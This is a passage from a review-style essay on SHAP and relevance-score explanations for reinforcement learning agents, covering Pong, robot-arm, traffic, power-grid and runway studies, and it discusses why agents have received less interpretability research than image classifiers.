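Beylier and colleagues then built their own versions of Pong to see how rewards affect relevance. One has the usual single ball. Another adds a second ball that is worth no points. In the third, the agent gains a point when the paddle hits the second ball and loses one when it misses. The two balls start from the middle in different vertical directions, so the agent must choose which to go for first.

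Most of the A2C agents' relevance fell on the first ball when the second ball was worthless, and on the second ball when it earned points. This makes sense because a hit on the second ball earns points at once, while the first ball earns points only if it gets past the opponent.

The researchers then gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball that had more relevance. Swapping the balls' colours in training did not change the pattern, so the agents were not just following the brighter one.

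Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some relevance and went for it in some of the trials. Beylier and colleagues regard this as an unintended strategy that the score alone would not reveal. The trials do not show why the agents went for the ball. They may have learned a general habit of tracking anything that moves like a ball, which would do little harm as long as they usually returned the right one.

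Another test in Pong showed that an object's size affects its relevance score. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball, it received much more relevance even in untrained agents. Some of the differences in relevance between objects therefore come from the method rather than the agent.

#### A simulated arm

Relevance can be summed in the same way for inputs other than pixels. Beylier and colleagues trained PPO agents to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agents receive an image and proprioception, which is information about the body, such as joint angles and muscle forces. The researchers added up the relevance of each channel.

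In one task, the arm uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Proprioception became more relevant at first, when most of the reward came from reaching the joystick. Vision became more relevant later, when the reward came from parking the car in the target area.

In the other task, a screen shows a colour and the arm has to press the matching one of four buttons. The agents relied more on proprioception than on vision. The buttons were always in the same place, so an agent could look at the screen and then make a memorised movement without looking at the buttons. To test this explanation, the researchers trained ten new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. The buttons had significantly more relevance for these agents than for ten agents trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009).

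The result fits the explanation but is weaker than the Breakout result. The agents with moving buttons hardly learned the task (their average performance was −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the others), so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they needed to see. A repeat with gradients pointed in the same direction but was inconclusive. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones. If they kept pressing the old positions, that would show they had memorised the movement.

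#### Choosing and labelling the objects

Someone has to decide in advance which objects to measure. In these experiments, the labels came from the game's memory, the objects' fixed positions or colours, or the simulator, so nobody had to draw outlines by hand. A camera in a real kitchen doesn't provide this information. Beylier and colleagues suggest using software that divides images into objects automatically, but its mistakes would affect the relevance scores.

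A fixed list of objects can also omit features the agent relies on. If an agent uses the distance between the ball and the paddle, the relevance of that distance will be divided between the two objects, and none of the scores will reflect the distance itself. The calculation also uses only inputs in which every listed object is visible and none overlap. This can exclude the moments when the ball hits a brick or the paddle, which are among the most important in the game.

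### SHAP outside games

In many applications of SHAP, the state is a short list of named measurements, so nobody has to label objects. Beechey and colleagues cite 11 studies that applied Shapley values to agents, mostly in particular applications, and object to such studies on theoretical grounds. The studies also differ in whether anyone compared the scores with independent evidence.

#### Traffic signals and power grids

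In *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla trained an agent to control the lights at a roundabout with real traffic data. The agent chooses among 11 phases, which are combinations of red and green lights. Its features are readings from detectors in the road, and SHAP estimates how much each reading contributes to the chosen phase. *The Real Deal* (2022), a review of traffic-signal control, describes what appears to be the same study and reports that the advance detectors had higher SHAP values because their readings are a better sign of congestion.

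Rizzo and colleagues compared the agent's choices with the actual traffic and concluded that SHAP gave meaningful explanations. This comparison can show that the agent responds to traffic, but not that SHAP divides the credit correctly among the detectors. When a queue of cars covers two detectors, their readings rise together, so many ways of dividing the credit between them would look reasonable. A simple check would be to switch off one detector at a time in the simulator and record which phases change.

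A more recent study, *SPOTting the Future* (2026), also uses a simulated junction, where a human operator decides whether to follow the agent's advice. It presents a disruption scenario that SHAP cannot explain well because SHAP scores only one time step. The researchers designed this scenario to demonstrate their own method, which looks ahead, so the scenario can show that such cases exist but not how often an operator would meet one.

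Other studies apply feature relevance methods to agents that control power grids. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, used Shapley values for agents that respond to emergencies. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed another feature-importance method for an agent that takes corrective action in a system of 36 buses, the points where power lines and equipment connect. They report that the method makes the agent more transparent and reliable, but scores calculated after training do not change what the agent does. At most, the scores can help operators judge when to rely on the agent, and showing that they do would require a test with operators.

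Real-world trials also don't test whether the relevance scores are correct. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) lists a study in which He and colleagues applied SHAP to a simulated drone and followed this with real-world tests. A successful flight shows that the policy works outside the simulator, but the flight doesn't depend on whether the SHAP values are right.

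#### A robot arm and a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) studies a robot arm that moves a lever from one angle to another. The policy takes eight features as input: three joint angles, how far the gripper is open, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs a movement for each of the three joints and a command to open or close the gripper. The agent learned in two simulators and then ran 15 episodes on the real arm.

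The distances depend on the joint angles, because bending a joint moves the gripper. KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, ignores this. It uses marginal averaging, so it can combine joint angles with distances that don't fit them. Remman and colleagues compared it with causal SHAP, whose characteristic function is

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_C = x_C)\right]$$

The $do$ means setting the features in $C$ to their current values and letting the features they influence change accordingly. The user has to supply an order that specifies which features can influence which.

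Suppose, for example, that a joint reading $q$ determines a distance $d$, with $d = q$. Both have an average of 0 and a current value of 1, and the policy outputs $d$. KernelSHAP gives all the credit to $d$, because changing $q$ alone does not change the output. In causal SHAP, setting $q$ to 1 also sets $d$ to 1, so either feature is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, and each gets 0.5.

If the policy used only $q$, causal SHAP would give all the credit to $q$, because setting the distance doesn't move the joint. Conditional averaging would still divide the credit equally. Causal SHAP therefore avoids crediting a feature merely because it is a sign of something the policy uses. But it still credits $q$ in the first case, where the network never uses it.

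The results on the real arm followed this pattern. Remman and colleagues examined one moment each of the arm pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. KernelSHAP generally attributed more importance to the two distances, and causal SHAP attributed more to the joint angles. While the arm was pulling, the distances accounted for over half of the total KernelSHAP scores for three of the four outputs.

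Remman and colleagues preferred the causal scores because they agreed better with intuition. They reasoned that the policy controls the joints, so it must need information about their positions. For the grasp, however, causal SHAP went against intuition by ranking the lever's current angle lowest overall. They called this curious, because the lever's position should matter a great deal for grasping it. They suggested that the angle's credit had gone to features earlier in the causal order.

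The study did not test either set of scores by changing the arm's inputs. The right test would also depend on the question. An engineer worried about a faulty joint sensor needs to know how the commands change when the sensor's reading changes but the arm's actual position does not. KernelSHAP comes closer to answering that. Causal SHAP is better suited to showing how the commands would differ if the joint really were at another angle, since the distances would then change too.

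#### Runways, with a second method as a check

Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues compared SHAP with another method in *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model*. They studied a NASA model that recommends which runways an airport should use for arrivals and departures. It learned by reinforcement learning from historical records, without controlling real traffic. Its features are the hour of the day, expected arrivals and departures, wind, visibility, cloud ceiling and general weather.

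For the comparison, they shuffled the values of one feature across the test cases and measured how much the model's accuracy dropped. A large drop means the model relies on that feature to recommend the right runways. The table shows the feature each method ranked first.

| Airport | Accuracy | First by SHAP | First by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte | 82% | Wind | Wind |
| Dallas/Fort Worth | 80% | Wind | Wind |
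| Denver | 53% | Wind | Hour of the day |

Ebensperger and colleagues argue that the SHAP values are accurate because the two methods give similar results. The methods agree at two airports but disagree about the most important feature at Denver, where the model was least accurate and an explanation would have been most useful.

How the researchers grouped the features may have caused some of the disagreement. The model has two inputs for wind and 24 for the hour of the day, which they combined into four groups of six. They averaged the SHAP values within each group, although Shapley values are designed to be added. If the two wind inputs had a total of 0.6, their group would score 0.3, but a group of six hour inputs with the same total would score 0.1. The hour of the day could therefore matter more than its SHAP score indicates.

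The methods also measure different things, because SHAP measures a feature's effect on the model's output, whether or not the recommendation is correct, while shuffling measures its effect on the model's accuracy. A feature that often leads the model to a wrong answer could have a high SHAP value and little effect on accuracy. Agreement between the two methods is therefore some evidence for both, but disagreement does not show which one is wrong. To find out whether the Denver model relies more on the wind or the hour, one could change each in the same test cases and count how often the recommended runways change.

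### Inputs that include images, language and tool results

A robot policy can also take a camera image, joint readings and a written instruction together as input. An agent built on a language model may take everything it has written and every result its tools have returned. The counts in Saulières's survey end too early to include the latest research on relevance scores for such agents.

For the robot, one could add up relevance by channel, as Beylier and colleagues did for the simulated arm, though the difference in size between the channels would matter more than it did there. Suppose the instruction provides 10 of the 1,000 pieces of input and receives 20 percent of the relevance. Its share is small next to the image's, but its relative relevance, as Lapuschkin and colleagues define it, is 20. Neither number shows whether the robot follows the instruction. Changing the input would be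 a better test, as it was with the recoloured bricks. With a cup and a plate on the table, one could change "pick up the cup" to "pick up the plate" and see where the arm goes.

Hiding one entry at a time from a text agent's record can miss important entries when two contain the same information, just as removing one chess piece can have no effect when another does the same job. Suppose an agent looks up a shop's opening hours, notes that the shop closes at six, and later uses this to plan a trip. Either the search result or the note is enough to make the plan, so hiding just one changes nothing and both score zero. Shapley values would divide the credit between them, but calculating them exactly requires considering every possible group of entries, and a record with 40 entries has about 1.1 trillion groups.

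Deleting a search result from the finished record is also different from the agent never having received it. If the search had failed, the agent might have tried another website and ended up with the same plan. Deleting the result afterwards measures how much the final decision relies on that text. To measure how much the search contributed to the outcome, researchers have to rerun the agent from that step without the result. CARL also reruns an agent from a chosen step, but it scores the agent's actions rather than the text that led to them.

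## Why agents have been studied less

Nobody has measured why researchers have studied agents less than classifiers. Several surveys suggest reasons, usually in a sentence or two, and other reasons are only inferred from how researchers have worked. Saulières is the most open about making an assumption, writing "We assume" that research on classifiers has influenced research on agents. Nearly all methods for classifiers explain either one decision or the whole model, which might be why only 13 works deal with a sequence of interactions. This could explain what researchers chose to study about agents, but not why so few chose to study agents.

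### A late start

Heuillet and colleagues (2020) attributed the difficulty partly to how recently deep reinforcement learning had reached human-level performance. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also call explaining agents a fairly novel field. They add that most research on explanations focused on neural networks for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) because those networks had become the best method for many tasks.

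Deep reinforcement learning began only shortly after deep classifiers became popular. AlexNet, which made deep classifiers popular, dates from 2012. Mnih and colleagues trained their first Atari agents in 2013, the year Simonyan and colleagues published their gradient maps, and Wang, Schaul and colleagues made gradient maps of an agent in 2015. A late start of one to three years could explain a shortage of papers on agents in 2016, but it explains a shortage in 2020 less well, unless classifiers' early lead attracted researchers who then built on each other's work.

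Network size can't explain why agents have been studied less, because classifiers were larger. The 2013 Atari network had fewer than a million parameters, compared with about 60 million in the classifier AlexNet. Heuillet and colleagues also mention that agents' networks can have millions of parameters, but the paper they cite for the parameter counts describes GPT-3, a language model.

The other reason Heuillet and colleagues give is that most methods for agents fit only one task or algorithm, and nothing was as general as LIME or SHAP. This is true of many of the methods they review, but it does not explain well why relevance scores are scarce. Later papers showed that LIME and SHAP themselves work on agents, and blurring the screen requires only the ability to run the network. Heuillet and colleagues partly anticipated this by recommending Shapley values as a promising route to a general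 method.

### Technical difficulties

Agents raise several technical problems. Researchers must choose which output to explain, rewards may come long after the actions that earned them, hiding a feature can create impossible states, and exact Shapley values take exponentially long to compute. Shi and colleagues write that most of the popular methods were made only for supervised learning and cannot be directly adapted to sequential decisions.

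Impossible inputs and exponential computation are also problems for classifiers, so they explain little of the difference, although explaining an agent's return takes far more computation than explaining a class score. The choice of output and the delay are more specific to agents. Towers gives the example of a chess move that captures a rook, removes a defender of the enemy king, and prepares checkmate. All three can correctly explain the move, but they concern effects at different points in the future.

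Researchers can still run classifier methods on agents despite these problems, but the results are harder to interpret. Towers cites a 2019 study in which Agogino and colleagues applied a range of classifier methods to agents and got "simple insights" but struggled to find "good intuitive explanations". Results like this may have discouraged further work, though that is an inference. Papers that use gradients or perturbation became rarer after 2020, soon after Atrey and colleagues published their criticism of saliency maps. But papers that use SHAP became more common over the same period, so researchers may have switched methods instead.

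The technical difficulties therefore explain the shortage of methods that deal with returns and sequences better than they explain the shortage of papers overall.

### Datasets, trained models and Atari

Researchers who want to explain an agent often have to train it first, whereas those studying a classifier can download a trained network and a labelled set of images and start the same day. Beylier and colleagues trained 160 agents for their main comparison.

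The idea that this held the field back is an inference, but Milani and colleagues describe a related problem. In 2022, they knew of only one benchmark with a principled way to include human judges, and it was meant to test how agents learn from hard-to-define rewards, not to test explanations.

Researchers who study agents do share some standard tasks. Towers, for example, uses Gymnasium, a software library that includes Atari games and CartPole. But Gymnasium does not give researchers the same agents to study, and two agents with equal scores may rely on different features, as A2C and QR-DQN did in Breakout.

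Training has also become less of an obstacle. Towers converted trained Atari agents into ones that predict each of their next rewards in two million steps. The conversion uses a technique in which a new agent first imitates an old one. Its inventors found that the new agent needed only a twentieth of the observations needed to train from scratch.

Chess can be used to test this explanation. Stockfish is free to download, positions are plentiful, and Puri and colleagues had annotated puzzles. If a lack of material were the main obstacle, chess should have attracted many relevance studies. But of the 44 methods for explaining agents that Towers lists, only SARFA is listed as tested on chess. Chess is only a rough test, because Stockfish chooses moves largely by searching ahead, so reinforcement learning researchers may not consider it a suitable agent.

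#### Concentration on Atari

Atari games were used to test 10 of the 44 methods, counting Pac-Man entries as Atari. Other test environments include gridworlds, driving simulators, StarCraft II and records from an intensive care unit. The list isn't exhaustive, but Milani and colleagues also found that test domains vary widely. Atari dominates research on saliency maps, but not on explaining agents in general.

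Working on only a few games narrows the findings but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of papers. Much research on classifiers used a single dataset, ImageNet, and still grew quickly, perhaps because everyone could compare results. Atari may even have made user studies easier, possibly because people already know the games. Six of the 10 methods tested on Atari had a user study, compared with eight of the other 34. These numbers are too small to settle the question, but they are not evidence that Atari held back research.

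#### No annotated correct explanations

Towers lists evaluation among the problems specific to agents. A classifier's input has one known correct output, while an agent may have several reasonable actions that lead to different outcomes. This may also have discouraged researchers from working on agents, but that is an inference.

Classifiers lack annotated explanations too, so their advantage here is smaller than it seems. Labels and bounding boxes are a convenient substitute, but they show what is in a picture and where, not which pixels the network used.

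Researchers can also create substitutes for annotations when they study agents. Milani and colleagues suggest benchmarks that use tasks simple enough that the right answer is known. In CartPole, for example, it should be possible to write the best policy as a decision tree, so researchers can check whether a method finds it. This check works only for methods that produce trees, but researchers can use planted cues to check relevance scores. The lack of annotations is a good reason for the shortage of tests, but it doesn't explain a shortage of new methods, because researchers can publish those without testing them well.

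### Demand and funding

Gajcin and Dusparic give examples of people who need explanations from classifiers and similar models. A doctor who uses an AI system for diagnosis has to trust it, and someone whose loan application fails wants to know what to change. Gajcin and Dusparic also write that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles users of automated decision systems to an explanation. Towers says more cautiously that the law contains guidelines on explanations.

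They do not say that this demand came earlier for classifiers or that it caused the gap, so both claims are inferences. The dates only partly support them, because researchers had published gradient maps, the grey-square method and layer-wise relevance propagation before the GDPR, which dates from 2016. Simonyan and colleagues, and Zeiler and Fergus, also worked with everyday photographs, not loans or medical scans. Demand from medicine, credit and law therefore doesn't explain why relevance methods began with classifiers, though it could explain why so much work on classifiers followed.

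Much of the demand for explanations of agents was still in the future. Heuillet and colleagues wrote in 2020 that promising applications in defence, finance and medicine would need explanations before society fully accepted them. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues still described the opacity of agents' networks as an obstacle to using agents in high-stakes work. This suggests that people hesitate to deploy agents they can't explain, and that the lack of deployment in turn gives researchers little reason to work on explanations.

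Two observations support the idea that demand matters. Work applying SHAP to agents has grown in areas such as traffic control and power grids, where engineers would have to answer for an agent's mistakes. Also, according to Gajcin and Dusparic, most methods for agents produce technical explanations for developers or experts, as one would expect if few members of the public depend on an agent's decision the way a loan applicant depends on a classifier's.

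Funding may also have played a part. Milani and colleagues trace the growing interest in explaining agents to a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The programme first focused on supervised learning and later widened to other tasks, including reinforcement learning. This is the clearest institutional cause given in the surveys, but Milani and colleagues do not say how much money went to each field.

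### Competition from other explanations

Researchers who want to explain an agent can choose methods that use its actions and rewards. These methods may have drawn effort away from relevance scores, but this is again an inference.

One way to select clips for a behaviour summary, which Milani and colleagues describe, is to measure how much the choice of action matters in each state:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

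In the Breakout example with Q-values of 6, 2 and 2, the importance is 4. It is 0 if the ball is moving away and all three Q-values are 5. The method also avoids showing similar-looking moments. Viewers learn what the agent does in critical situations, but not which features it uses.

Saulières illustrates reward decomposition with a robot that works alongside a person. A chart compares two possible speeds on four types of reward, so viewers can see what the robot would gain and lose by going faster. However, Milani and colleagues point out that someone has to divide the rewards into types before training starts. Many relevance methods can instead be applied to an agent that has already been trained.

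A counterfactual state is a situation close to the real one, but in which the agent would have acted differently. For a Ms. Pac-Man agent that moves right, a network can generate a similar screen on which it would move left. The generated screen isn't always useful. In an example that Saulières reproduces, an older method produced a screen without Ms. Pac-Man, while a newer one showed part of her on the left side of the maze.

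People may find some of these alternatives more helpful. In a user survey by Towers, participants preferred explanations based on videos of the agent's past behaviour to two kinds of saliency map 80.7 percent of the time, and rated the videos about one point higher on a five-point scale. Towers designed the videos, and people may prefer an explanation without understanding the agent better, but results like these could lead researchers to abandon saliency maps.

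Saulières lists eight works on reward decomposition and five on counterfactual states, far fewer than on relevance scores, so there is little sign that either approach replaced relevance scores. A more common alternative is a policy that people can read directly, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. Saulières counts 88 such works, half of all those that explain policies, although eight of them did not focus on making the policy interpretable. But researchers can build readable classifiers too, so this alternative doesn't by itself explain a difference between the fields.

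Counterfactual explanations show a similar gap. Gajcin and Dusparic note that researchers have studied them extensively in supervised learning but have rarely applied them to agents. If relevance scores had fallen behind only because better methods existed for agents, counterfactuals should have done well, since they are easy to understand. The lag in both methods suggests a cause that affects explanations of agents in general, rather than a weakness specific to relevance scores.

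### The move to language models

In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues complained about the shortage of work on agents, before large language models became a main subject of interpretability research. Many interpretability researchers now study how these models work internally, such as which features represent a concept and how a network combines them. This work may have drawn people away from agents, but it cannot explain how the gap began.

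It could explain why the gap has persisted. If so, there should be fewer new papers on relevance scores for game and robot agents from about 2023 onwards. Saulières's selection stops at 2024, which is too early to show a clear trend.

*CARL* (2025), *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) and *CRISP* (2026) all score the steps of agents built on language models. But work on older kinds of agent continued in the same two years. Beechey and Şimşek introduced FastSVERL, Beylier and colleagues followed relevance through training on Atari, and Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console. These examples don't show how much of this work there would have been without language models.

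The two subjects also overlap. Towers notes that developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check, and that this encourages the models to reason with later steps in mind. A language model that searches the web and acts on the results is also an agent. Some of the apparent move away from agents may therefore be a move to agents that take a long text as input instead of a screen.

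### Why simulators have not closed the gap

Agents are in one respect easier to study than classifiers of photographs. Researchers can change one object in a simulator, have the program redraw the scene correctly, and watch what the agent does next. They can't do the same with a photograph of a robin on a branch, because they can't move the branch and take the same picture again.

CEMA, by Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), rolls a driving simulation back to just before a car acted, makes the car do something else, and runs the simulation forward. It then looks for the changes with the largest causal effect. Participants ranked its explanations about as highly as the best human-written ones. But CEMA uses no information from the car's policy, as Towers points out. It can explain the consequences of an action, but not which features led the agent to choose it.

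Technical difficulty does not seem to be the main reason for the gap, since simulators should have made agents a popular subject for testing relevance methods. Yet Atrey and colleagues found that researchers rarely tested their interpretations of the maps. Part of the reason may be practical, since Atrey and colleagues needed the rewritten games in Toybox to move objects around. Habit probably mattered too. Greydanus and colleagues blurred the screen around the ball, as one would with a photograph, although someone could have moved the ball within the game. This fits Saulières's assumption that research on classifiers shaped research on agents.

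Simulators don't settle every dispute either. Shi and colleagues object that the tests by Atrey and colleagues don't work for agents with memory, and that the tests measure whether maps agree with human inspection, when the aim is to find what the model relies on.

Some agents work in settings that have no good simulator. One method in Towers's list used records from an intensive care unit, and nobody can rerun a patient's stay with a different treatment. The advantage over photographs doesn't apply to such agents.

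### Time or reinforcement learning

Agents differ from image classifiers in several ways at once, so comparing only these two cannot show which difference matters. Other systems share some of the differences:

| System | Input extends over time | Learns from labelled answers | Affects its next input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | Yes | No |
| Video classifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| System that picks advertisements | No | No | No |
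| Robot that imitates demonstrations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atari agent trained on rewards | Yes | No | Yes |

If agents have been studied less because they process inputs over time, we would expect video classifiers to have been neglected too. If the cause is a lack of labels, we would expect the same of systems that pick advertisements. If the cause is that an agent affects its own input, we would expect robots that imitate demonstrations to have received as little attention as Atari agents.

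Shi and colleagues mention methods that extend Grad-CAM and a related technique to show which moments of a video mattered, but say that most of these require a specially designed network. They also cite only a few studies that explain how recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, use information over time. Both remarks suggest that the difficulty of handling time causes some of the delay in studying agents. But the remarks date from 2021, and the researchers had a reason to emphasise what was missing because they were introducing a method for handling time.

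Their evidence on time series is harder to use. They list several established methods for finding which series helps predict another, including Granger causality. These methods describe relationships in the data, usually among a few measurements rather than thousands of pixels. They don't show which parts of a series a trained classifier relied on, so they are weak evidence about whether relevance scores for time-series classifiers arrived late.

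A proper comparison would divide the number of papers on relevance scores for each kind of system in the table by the total number of papers on that kind of system. Even then, video might have a lower ratio because its files are large and take a lot of computation to process, rather than because events unfold over time. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing classifiers and agents that use the same recordings. For example, they could train one network to name the manoeuvre in a driving video and another to steer the car, and record how much extra work each one takes to explain.
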